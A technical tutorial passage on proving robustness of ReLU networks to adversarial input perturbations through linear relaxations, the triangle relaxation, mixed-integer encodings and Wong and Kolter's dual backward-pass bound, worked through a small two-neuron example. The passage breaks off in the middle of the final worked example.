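# Linear relaxation of ReLU networks and dual bounds on output sensitivity

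## ReLU networks, input perturbations and the outputs they can reach

A feedforward neural network computes its output in a series of simple steps. Each step multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds constants and passes the results on. Between steps, a ReLU network replaces every negative number with zero, using the function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network's output can be very sensitive to small changes in its input. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs may change its answer when somebody alters the pixels by amounts no person would notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Trying many small changes can reveal a failure, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists, because infinitely many inputs lie near any given image. Neural network verification tries to prove whether such a failure exists.

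Linear relaxation is one of the main tools for such proofs. It replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities that the true network always satisfies, which turns a hard search for the network's worst output into an easy search over a somewhat larger set. This gives a guaranteed bound on the worst output, but usually not its exact value. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) showed how to compute such a bound with one backward pass through a slightly modified network, without an optimization solver. In *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018) used such bounds above and below each output to enclose all the outputs in a box, and measured the network's sensitivity by the box's volume.

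### The network and the allowed inputs

Write x for the input, a list of d numbers, and set h⁽⁰⁾ = x. Layer k has a weight matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ and a bias vector b⁽ᵏ⁾, and computes

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, then h⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),

taking the maximum entry by entry. The entries of z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the pre-activations, the values that enter the ReLUs. The last layer, number L, has no ReLU, so the output is y = z⁽ᴸ⁾, and f(x) stands for the whole map from x to y. In a classifier y has one entry per class and the largest entry wins. The margin is the entry for the correct class minus the entry for a rival.

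A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as a running example. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)

y1 = h1 + h2 + 1 and y2 = h1 − h2

Both weight matrices have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first bias vector is zero and the second is (1, 0). At the clean input (0, 0), both hidden neurons give zero and the output is (1, 0), so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 1.

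The perturbations need a size limit, usually a norm ball. In the l-infinity norm, the size of a change is its largest absolute entry, so the ball of radius ε around x contains every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate i. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change independently by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The general l-p norm of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1; p = 2 gives straight-line distance, and p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes. With ε = 1 around the origin of the plane, the l-infinity ball is a square, the l-2 ball is a disc and the l-1 ball is a diamond. The l-infinity and l-1 balls are common in this field because linear constraints describe them exactly, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. The running example uses the square, so x1 and x2 each range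 over [−1, 1].

A proof for a ball covers only the inputs in that ball. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, in which case a certificate at that radius does not cover the rotated image.

### The reachable set

The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network gives as the input ranges over the ball:

R = { f(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }.

Once every hidden neuron is fixed as either on (z ≥ 0, so h = z) or off (z ≤ 0, so h = 0), the network is a linear map plus a constant. The inputs consistent with these choices form a polytope (a region with flat faces) if the input ball is one, and the network maps that polytope to another polytope. The reachable set is therefore a union of polytopes, as *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) notes, and this union is generally not convex. For example, a network with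 a single input x and the two outputs max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, and max(0, x) traces a line that bends at x = 0.

In the running example, the two diagonals of the input square separate the on and off cases, and each quarter of the square has its own formula.

| Quarter of the input square | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output (y1, y2) | What the outputs trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | (1 + 2·x1, 2·x2) | filled triangle (1, 0), (3, 2), (3, −2) |
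| Top | on | off | (1 + x1 + x2, x1 + x2) | segment from (1, 0) to (3, 2) |
| Bottom | off | on | (1 + x1 − x2, x2 − x1) | segment from (1, 0) to (3, −2) |
| Left | off | off | (1, 0) | a single point |

The two segments are edges of the triangle and the point is one of its corners, so the reachable set is exactly the triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 2) and (3, −2). This set happens to be convex, but reachable sets need not be. Its vertical side has length 4 and its width is 2, so its area is 4. The exact minimum and maximum of each output give the smallest box around it, [1, 3] × [−2, 2], which has area 8, so even exact bounds on each output enclose twice the area of the reachable set.

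The margin can also be computed exactly. Subtracting the two outputs gives y1 − y2 = 1 + 2·h2. Since h2 is never negative, the margin is at least 1, and the network predicts class 1 for every input in the square.

The box alone does not prove this, because it contains the point (1, 2), where class 2 would win, although no input in the square produces that output. Subtracting the largest y2, which is 2, from the smallest y1, which is 1, gives a margin of −1. But these values occur at different inputs, since y2 reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1), where y1 is 3. To prove a classification, it is better to bound the margin directly than to bound each output and subtract.

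### Sound and complete verifiers

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, define the certification problem as showing that R lies inside a safe set S of acceptable outputs. An over-approximation is a simpler set that contains all of R, so if it lies inside S, R does too. If part of the over-approximation lies outside S, that part may contain real outputs or, as with the point (1, 2), none.

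A sound verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A complete verifier, as Liu and colleagues define it, never returns "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. A verifier that uses the box to analyze the running example is sound but incomplete, because it never certifies a false claim but cannot certify the true claim that class 1 always wins. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) ranks soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verifiers for safety purposes. A guarantee requires soundness because an unsound verifier can certify false claims, while an incomplete one may only fail to certify some true ones.

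Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that raising the limit lets it settle more cases.

### Why a lower bound is a proof

A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest (or largest) value of a linear function, such as 2u − 3v, over all points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. These points form a polytope, and if the polytope is bounded, at least one of its corners attains the minimum. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

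Let m* be the true minimum of the margin over the ball. Every perturbed input that an attacker tries has a margin of m* or more, so trying inputs yields only upper bounds on m*. A lower bound on m* applies to every input in the ball, including those the attacker has not tried. If a calculation guarantees m* ≥ 0.3, for example, no input in the ball has a margin below 0.3, so this rival class cannot win. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness as a positive minimum margin over all rivals, so a classifier with K classes needs K − 1 such bounds.

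Any positive lower bound on m* certifies the input, even if the bound is loose. A bound of 0.01 works as well as the exact value, while a bound of −0.5 is inconclusive. Relaxation is useful because a loose bound can be enough. Enlarging the set can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the minimum over any over-approximation of R is a valid lower bound on m*. If linear inequalities describe the over-approximation, finding that minimum is a linear program.

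### Two cases per unstable neuron

Without a relaxation, the obstacle is the on/off choice at each ReLU. Suppose a pre-activation z provably stays between l and u for all inputs in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always passes z through, and if u ≤ 0, it always gives zero. In either case the neuron is stable and behaves linearly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable because the bounds leave both cases possible. In the running example, z1 and z2 each range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. Around the clean input (3, 0), with the same radius of 1, both pre-activations would range over [1, 5], so both neurons would be stable and the network exactly linear on the whole ball. Stability thus depends on the input, the radius and the tightness of the bounds. A neuron whose pre-activation never changes sign still counts as unstable if l and u are too loose to show it.

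With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each of which leaves an ordinary linear program. A mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values, packs all the patterns into one problem. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU one binary variable a and write h = max(0, z) as

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

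Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. Setting a = 0 turns the third into h ≤ 0 and forces h = 0. In the running example, where l = −2 and u = 2, the upper constraints on the first neuron are h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a1). The second neuron has the same two constraints with its own variable a2, and minimizing the margin over the four combinations of a1 and a2 gives exactly 1. Stable neurons need no binary variable. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes linear and each ReLU is replaced by its triangle relaxation.

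### How hard the exact problem is

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds a solution in polynomial time in every case. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them. The NP-completeness claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof.

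The first half of the NP-completeness proof must show that solutions can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they didn't show that some suitable input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active and solve the resulting linear program, which also gives the missing bound on the length of the input's description.

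The second half shows that the problem is hard by building a network that encodes a logical formula, with input values of 0 and 1 standing for the two truth values. The network therefore has to reject every other input value. The component that Katz and colleagues designed to do this also accepts every value between 0 and 1. The repaired version computes max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

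Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. But it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the hardness comes from their on/off choices.

Exact analysis of a ReLU network can be slow even when the network has few inputs. A network with d inputs, L − 1 hidden layers and at most n neurons in each can have on the order of n^((L−1)d) linear regions, and a brute-force method visits them all. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the standard conjecture that testing logical formulas for a satisfying assignment takes exponential time. The paper also shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum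 to within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time method can guarantee for all networks that its bound is within, say, a factor of ten of the true maximum.

Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, though, and exact verifiers have improved a great deal. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLUs each. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000, largely because most of the neurons were stable. For one classifier of handwritten digits, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the classifier robust on all the others. Salman and colleagues note that the same method runs much more slowly on normally trained networks than on ones trained with relaxation bounds.

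*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record. The best tools combine branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases such as a neuron being on or off, with fast linear bounds on each case, so exact verification now relies heavily on relaxation as well. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programs only for smaller networks. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, it left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Timeouts ranged from 1.3% on the easiest network to 14.3% on the hardest.

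## Replacing one ReLU with linear inequalities

A linear relaxation can replace each ReLU separately. For a neuron with pre-activation z and output h = max(0, z), it uses linear inequalities in z and h that hold for every allowed input. Constructing these inequalities requires lower and upper bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, and any valid bounds work. If the bounds show that the neuron is stable, a linear equation describes it exactly, with h = 0 when u ≤ 0 and h = z when l ≥ 0.

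Only the unstable case, l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. The graph of the ReLU then runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and rises to (u, u). Linear inequalities cannot describe this bent line exactly, because their solutions form a convex set, meaning one that contains the segment between any two of its points. The segment from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies above the graph between its endpoints, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains points that the ReLU never produces.

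### The triangle relaxation

The same segment gives the upper limit. Because max(0, z) is a convex function, a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph in between. The line through (l, 0) and (u, u) has slope u/(u − l) and equals zero at z = l. From below, max(0, z) is never less than 0 and never less than z. Together these facts give the triangle relaxation:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

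The triangle's corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The three inequalities also imply l ≤ z ≤ u, so z needs no separate bounds. Both hidden neurons in the running example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper inequality is h ≤ z/2 + 1 and the corners are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2).

The upper line is valid only for unstable neurons. Around the clean input (3, 0), where z1 ranges over [1, 5], the formula would give h ≤ 5(z − 1)/4. At z = 1 this means h ≤ 0, but the neuron's true output is 1. A verifier that applied the formula to every neuron would rule out real inputs and could certify false claims. The full linear program in Wong and Kolter therefore has separate constraints for neurons that are always off, always on and unstable.

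### Why no convex set is tighter

The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], meaning the smallest convex set that contains the graph. The triangle is convex and contains the graph, so it contains the hull. Its three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the corners and therefore the whole triangle.

No further linear inequality in z and h can therefore tighten the relaxation, because any valid one already holds throughout the triangle. The same is true of any nonlinear inequality whose solutions form a convex set. Salman and colleagues call the triangle the optimal convex relaxation of the ReLU, but stress that it is optimal for a single nonlinear constraint, not for the whole network. A relaxation that constrains several neurons jointly, or that uses the separate inputs that add up to z, can be tighter.

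### How much the triangle adds

All of the error lies above the graph. At any given z, the smallest h in the triangle is exactly max(0, z), while the largest is the height of the upper line. For negative z the vertical gap between the two is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z approaches zero. For positive z it is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z moves away from zero. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

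−ul/(u − l).

This is positive because l is negative. The triangle's flat side has length −l and its height is u, so its area is −ul/2. In the running example the area is 2 and the largest gap is 1, which occurs at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1.

| l | u | Largest gap | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
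| −4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| −2 | 20 | 1.82 | 20 |

Doubling both bounds doubles the gap and quadruples the area. The bounds can double because the ball grows, or because a cruder calculation for the same ball returns [−4, 4] when [−2, 2] would have been valid. The gap is always smaller than both −l and u, so a nearly stable neuron, with one bound close to zero, has a small gap even if the other bound is far from zero.

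The gap matters more than the area for the final bound, because an error in h reaches the output multiplied by a weight. Anderson and colleagues, in their work on partitioning the input set, bound this error for a network with one hidden layer when the relaxed and true problems have their maximum at the same input. The relaxation then overestimates the maximum by at most the sum of the neurons' largest gaps, each multiplied by that neuron's weight in the quantity being maximized, counting only neurons with positive weights. Neurons with negative weights add no error because maximizing pushes their outputs down to the lower sides of the triangle, where the relaxation agrees with the ReLU. The same bound holds if the two maxima occur at different inputs, because the true maximum is at least the network's value at the input where the relaxed problem has its maximum.

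A larger ball loosens the relaxation because more neurons become unstable and the triangles of those already unstable get bigger. Wong and Kolter plotted this effect for random networks with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The relaxed set of outputs matched the true one closely for small ε but became much too large as ε rose to 0.25.

### The same triangle in the mixed-integer encoding

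The exact mixed-integer encoding has the same two lower limits on h as the triangle. Its upper limits, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a), involve the binary variable a. Suppose that a may now take any value from 0 to 1. Multiplying h ≤ u·a by −l and h ≤ z − l(1 − a) by u, both positive numbers, and adding the results makes a cancel:

(u − l)h ≤ u(z − l).

This is the triangle's upper line. Conversely, every point of the triangle satisfies the relaxed constraints with a = h/u, so the relaxed encoding allows exactly the triangle. In the running example, the point z = 0, h = 1 corresponds to a = 1/2, halfway between off (a = 0) and on (a = 1).

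*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows a slightly stronger property, that this encoding is ideal for a ReLU with a single input z. An encoding is ideal if every corner of its relaxed version has whole-number values for the binary variables. Here the corners, written as (z, h, a), are (l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1). A linear program over z, h and a for one such neuron therefore always has a best solution with the neuron fully on or fully off. Fractional values appear once the neuron is part of a network, because other constraints cut across this shape and create new corners.

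Whether the relaxed encoding matches the triangle depends on its constants. Such encodings are called big-M formulations, after the large number M used to switch a constraint off. When a is binary, they are exact for any large enough M. Once a is relaxed, an M larger than necessary gives the triangle for an interval wider than [l, u]. For example, with l = −1 and u = 3, the correct constants give a largest gap of 0.75 between the upper bound and the ReLU, but using M = 3 on both sides gives h ≤ (z + 3)/2, which allows h = 1.5 at z = 0.

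Tjeng and colleagues measured how loosening the bounds affects verification time. On a classifier of handwritten digits, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as several earlier verifiers had done. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds. Most of that time went into computing bounds for the neurons, but the search itself also slowed, from 0.08 to 133 seconds. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) also says that the strength of the formulation depends heavily on these constants.

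The bounds also depend on the weights, so training can make them narrower. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) applies this to networks that stand in for complicated functions inside optimization problems. Penalizing wide bounds, unstable neurons and relaxation error during training cut the time to solve the resulting mixed-integer programs by up to four orders of magnitude.

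### Where the relaxation came from

Ehlers (2017) introduced the triangle in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as one part of an exact verifier. General-purpose solvers were slow on these problems because they had to try many on/off patterns. Ehlers used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula, to choose the states of the neurons one at a time. Before each new choice, a linear program with triangles for the undecided neurons checked whether the choices so far could still lead to a solution. If not, the search discarded every pattern that began with those choices.

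Ehlers gave a similar relaxation for max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs. Salman and colleagues note that this relaxation is not optimal, although Ehlers described it as the tightest possible set of linear constraints. For example, with two inputs that each range over [0, 1], the constraints allow an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. The ReLU constraints are the tightest possible.

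Wong and Kolter adopted the triangle but dropped the search, and obtained guarantees from the relaxed problem alone. Wang and colleagues built their sensitivity measure on the same relaxation, but their printed constraints need correcting. The slope M and the constant d of the upper line are left undefined, and one symbol is used for both the pre-activation and the previous layer's output. Read literally, one constraint requires a layer's outputs to be at least as large as the values entering the layer. This would exclude the allowed input (1, −1) in the running example, which gives h1 = 0 although x1 = 1. The correct constraints compare h with the pre-activation z, and each unstable neuron has M = u/(u − l) and d = −ul/(u − l).

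### One line below instead of two

Many verifiers give up part of the triangle's precision for speed. They keep the upper line but replace the two lower sides with a single line through the origin:

h ≥ αz, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

If only one line bounds h from above and one from below, a verifier can replace h with a linear expression in z, write z in terms of the previous layer, and continue back to the input without a linear-programming solver.

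The line is valid for every α in this range. If z is positive, αz is at most z, and if z is negative, αz is at most 0. A slope above 1 would fail for positive z, and a slope below 0 would fail for negative z. The new inequality is a weighted average of the two it replaces, with weight 1 − α on h ≥ 0 and α on h ≥ z. Every point of the triangle therefore satisfies it, but some points outside the triangle do too.

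The region between the two lines has vertical sides of length −αl at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u, so its area is (u − l)(−αl + (1 − α)u)/2. When α = 0 or α = 1, one vertical side has length zero and the region is a triangle, larger than the triangle relaxation. When α = u/(u − l), the two lines are parallel and the region is a parallelogram with twice the area of the triangle relaxation.

| Region for (z, h) | Corners | Area | l = −2, u = 2 | l = −1, u = 3 |
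|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle relaxation | (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, u) | −ul/2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| One lower line, α = 0 | (l, 0), (u, 0), (u, u) | u(u − l)/2 | 4 | 6 |
| One lower line, α = 1 | (l, l), (l, 0), (u, u) | −l(u − l)/2 | 4 | 2 |
| One lower line, α = u/(u − l) | (l, αl), (l, 0), (u, u), (u, αu) | −ul | 4 | 3 |
| Interval bounds | (l, 0), (u, 0), (u, u), (l, u) | u(u − l) | 8 | 12 |

The last row is the box obtained by recording only the ranges of z and h, without the relation between them. It has the largest area in the table, but it excludes negative values of h, which a lower line with α > 0 allows.

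According to Salman and colleagues, the verifiers Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use the parallel line, while CROWN and DeepPoly let the slope vary and get better results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. Wong and Kolter also choose α = u/(u − l), although their dual problem leaves α free to take any value from 0 to 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose the slope. DeepPoly takes whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 gives the smaller area, so α = 1 if u > −l and α = 0 if u < −l. α-CROWN is slower and adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the bound on the output.

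Area is only a rough guide to the best slope. In the running example, all three single-line regions have area 4, but they give very different bounds on the margin, which equals 1 + 2·h2. Since z2 can be as low as −2, the slopes α = 0, 1/2 and 1 allow h2 to fall to 0, −1 and −2, so the lower bounds on the margin are 1, −1 and −3. Of these, only the bound from α = 0 proves that the network always predicts class 1, and it is also the exact minimum. The order reverses for h2 − z2, whose minimum is 0. The slope α = 1 gives this minimum exactly, while α = 0 gives only −2. The best slope for a neuron therefore depends on which output is being bounded.

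## The linear program for the whole network and its dual

To bound an output of the network, a verifier combines the relaxations of all the neurons into one linear program. The variables are the perturbed input h⁽⁰⁾ and every later z⁽ᵏ⁾ and h⁽ᵏ⁾, while x is the clean input and stays fixed. The program needs valid bounds l and u for each hidden neuron, which the verifier computes beforehand, layer by layer.

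### The primal program

The program minimizes c·y, where y = z⁽ᴸ⁾ is the output and c is a fixed list of numbers, subject to these constraints:

| Part of the network | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Input, each coordinate i | xᵢ − ε ≤ h⁽⁰⁾ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε |
| Layers k = 1, …, L | z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ |
| Hidden neuron, always off | h = 0 |
| Hidden neuron, always on | h = z |
| Hidden neuron, unstable | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, (u − l)h − uz ≤ −ul |

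The last inequality is the upper line of the triangle, multiplied through by u − l. The values the real network computes on any allowed input satisfy every constraint, so the program's minimum is at most the true minimum of c·y.

The vector c determines which quantity the program bounds. Setting cᵢ = 1 and every other entry to zero gives a lower bound on output i. For an upper bound, we set cᵢ = −1, so that the program minimizes −yᵢ, and flip the sign of the result. To bound a margin, we set the entry for the correct class to 1, the entry for the competing class to −1, and the rest to zero. In the running example, c = (1, 0) gives the smallest y1, c = (−1, 0) gives the largest, and c = (1, −1) gives the smallest margin. The constraints are the same each time. A network with m outputs needs 2m programs to bound every output from below and above.

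A general-purpose solver can find the exact minimum, but it is slow for large networks, especially when bounding each hidden neuron requires a separate program. Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the dual program, where any feasible point gives a guaranteed bound.

### Bounds from combining constraints

A dual bound comes from adding multiples of the constraints. In the running example, h2 ≥ α·z2, so the margin 1 + 2·h2 is at least 1 + 2α(x1 − x2), which is at least 1 − 4α over the input square. Each constraint used is multiplied by a number. These multipliers are the variables of the dual program, which maximizes the resulting lower bound.

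To do this for a whole network, write each constraint as an expression that must be zero, or zero or less, and give it a multiplier:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| z⁽ᵏ⁾ − W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ᵏ⁾ = 0 | ν⁽ᵏ⁾, any sign |
| h⁽⁰⁾ − x − ε ≤ 0 | ξ⁺ ≥ 0 |
| x − ε − h⁽⁰⁾ ≤ 0 | ξ⁻ ≥ 0 |
| −h ≤ 0 (unstable neurons) | μ ≥ 0 |
| z − h ≤ 0 (unstable neurons) | τ ≥ 0 |
| (u − l)h − uz + ul ≤ 0 (unstable neurons) | λ ≥ 0 |

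The stable neurons need no multipliers, because we can substitute h = 0 or h = z into the other constraints. The Lagrangian is c·y plus the sum of every expression on the left times its multiplier.

Weak duality, the fact that makes the bound valid, takes only a few lines to prove. Fix any multipliers with the required signs, and let g be the smallest value of the Lagrangian over all z and h, whether or not they satisfy the constraints. At a point that does satisfy them, the equalities contribute zero and the inequalities contribute zero or less, so the Lagrangian is at most c·y. But g is at most the Lagrangian at that point. Therefore g ≤ c·y at every feasible point, including the best one, and

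g ≤ minimum of the linear program ≤ true minimum of c·y.

Nothing in this argument requires the multipliers to be good ones.

### From the Lagrangian to a backward pass

The Lagrangian is linear in z and h, which may take any values, so its minimum is −∞ unless the coefficient of every variable is zero. Write

ν̂⁽ᵏ⁾ = (W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)ᵀν⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾,

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the matrix. Collecting the coefficients then gives four conditions:

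- for the output, ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c;
- for h at an unstable neuron, (u − l)λ − μ − τ = ν̂;
- for z at an unstable neuron, ν = uλ − τ;
- for the input, ξ⁺ − ξ⁻ = ν̂⁽⁰⁾.

Wong and Kolter print the third condition with μ in place of τ, which doesn't match their assignment of multipliers. The slip is harmless because it only swaps the names of two multipliers whose total can be split freely between them.

Starting from ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −c, these conditions determine the multipliers backward, one layer at a time. At an unstable neuron with ν̂ ≥ 0, we take μ = τ = 0 and λ = ν̂/(u − l), which gives ν = uν̂/(u − l). If ν̂ < 0, we take λ = 0, so μ and τ must add up to −ν̂. We can choose any α from 0 to 1 and set τ = −αν̂ and μ = −(1 − α)ν̂, which gives ν = αν̂.

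| Hidden neuron | Value of ν passed back |
|---|---|
| Always off | 0 |
| Always on | ν̂ |
| Unstable, ν̂ ≥ 0 | uν̂/(u − l) |
| Unstable, ν̂ < 0 | αν̂ |

When the backward pass reaches a layer, the bound depends on each neuron's output h with coefficient −ν̂. If ν̂ is positive, the worst case is a large h, so the upper line of the relaxation applies, with slope u/(u − l). If ν̂ is negative, the worst case is a small h, and the multipliers τ and μ combine the triangle's two lower sides into a single lower bound h ≥ αz, whose slope α is the free variable of the dual.

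Wong and Kolter call this recursion a dual network. It takes −c as its input, multiplies by the transposed weight matrices in reverse order, and at each unstable neuron applies a leaky ReLU, a function with one slope for positive values and another for negative ones. The dual network closely resembles backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's gradients. If every neuron is stable, the two are the same up to sign, and ν̂⁽⁰⁾ is minus the gradient of c·y with respect to the input.

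The recursion always sets either λ or μ + τ to zero. Wong and Kolter justify this by complementarity, which allows a multiplier to be positive at the optimum only if its constraint holds with equality. They argue that the upper line and a lower side cannot both hold with equality, but both do at the triangle's corners (l, 0) and (u, u). As a result, if another method supplied bounds l and u tighter than those the earlier layers of the program imply, even the best α may fall short of the program's optimum, although every bound remains valid. If the earlier layers already keep z within [l, u], the best α reaches the optimum.

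### The objective J

Putting these multipliers into the Lagrangian leaves only constants. The result is the dual objective in Wong and Kolter's Theorem 1:

J = −Σₖ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·b⁽ᵏ⁾ − x·ν̂⁽⁰⁾ − ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ + Σ l·max(0, ν).

The first sum runs over all layers, and the last runs over only the unstable neurons. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v.

The first term collects the biases, each multiplied by its effect on the objective after the relaxation. The second is the contribution of the clean input, and the third is the most that a perturbation can subtract. The last term comes from the upper lines, which don't pass through the origin. An unstable neuron with positive ν̂ has λ = ν̂/(u − l), so its constant ulλ equals lν, which is negative because l is. Neurons with negative ν̂ add nothing to the last term because the lower line αz passes through the origin.

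When all the neurons are stable, the last term disappears and J is exact. In the running example around the clean input (3, 0), both neurons' pre-activations range over [1, 5], so both are stable. For the margin, c = (1, −1) and ν⁽²⁾ = (−1, 1). Multiplying by the transposed output weights gives ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (0, −2), which passes through the two neurons unchanged. Multiplying that by the transposed first-layer weights gives ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = (−2, 2). The bias term is 1, the clean-input term is 6, and the perturbation term is −4, so J = 3. The true margin over this region is 1 + 2(x1 − x2), and its minimum is also 3, at x = (2, 1).

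*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) rebuilds this calculation from separate parts, one for each operation in the network. The paper shows that taking the dual of a linear layer introduces no looseness, so all the looseness comes from the nonlinear operations. Its version also covers skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more layers to a later one. These connections run in the opposite direction in the dual network.

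### The input term and dual norms

The perturbation enters J through the minimum of −ν̂⁽⁰⁾·δ over all allowed changes δ to the input. In the l-infinity ball, each coordinate can change independently by up to ε. The worst change sets δᵢ to ε where ν̂⁽⁰⁾ᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative, which lowers the bound by ε times the l-1 norm of ν̂⁽⁰⁾.

For any other norm, the same problem defines the dual norm:

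‖v‖∗ = maximum of v·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The input term becomes −ε‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖∗, and Wong and colleagues prove the bound in this general form. The dual of an l-p norm is the l-q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality states that |v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q‖δ‖_p, and some δ always reaches equality, so this step adds no looseness. The l-2 norm is its own dual, and the worst δ points along v. The dual of l-1 is l-infinity, the largest absolute entry, because a limited total change has the most effect when all of it goes to the most influential coordinate. Later bound-propagation methods finish with the same step, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) and *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describe.

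With an l-2 ball, the primal problem is no longer a linear program, since finitely many linear inequalities cannot describe a disc. It is still convex, and the rest of the dual derivation doesn't change.

For the margin in the running example around (0, 0), the backward pass gives ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = (−2α, 2α) if both neurons use the same α, and no neuron has a positive ν. With ε = 1 the bounds are:

| Input ball | Dual norm of (−2α, 2α) | J | J at α = 1/2 |
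|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity (square) | 4α | 1 − 4α | −1 |
| l-2 (disc) | 2√2·α | 1 − 2√2·α | −0.41 |
| l-1 (diamond) | 2α | 1 − 2α | 0 |

The true minimum is 1 for all three balls. The bound improves from the square to the diamond because each ball contains the next. But at α = 1/2 none of the bounds is positive, so none proves that the network always predicts class 1.

### The running example in full

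Return to the square around (0, 0), where both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper slope is 1/2. The clean input and the first bias vector are zero, and the second bias vector is (1, 0). The formula for J therefore reduces to

J = c₁ − ‖ν̂⁽⁰⁾‖₁ − 2·(sum of the positive entries of ν⁽¹⁾).

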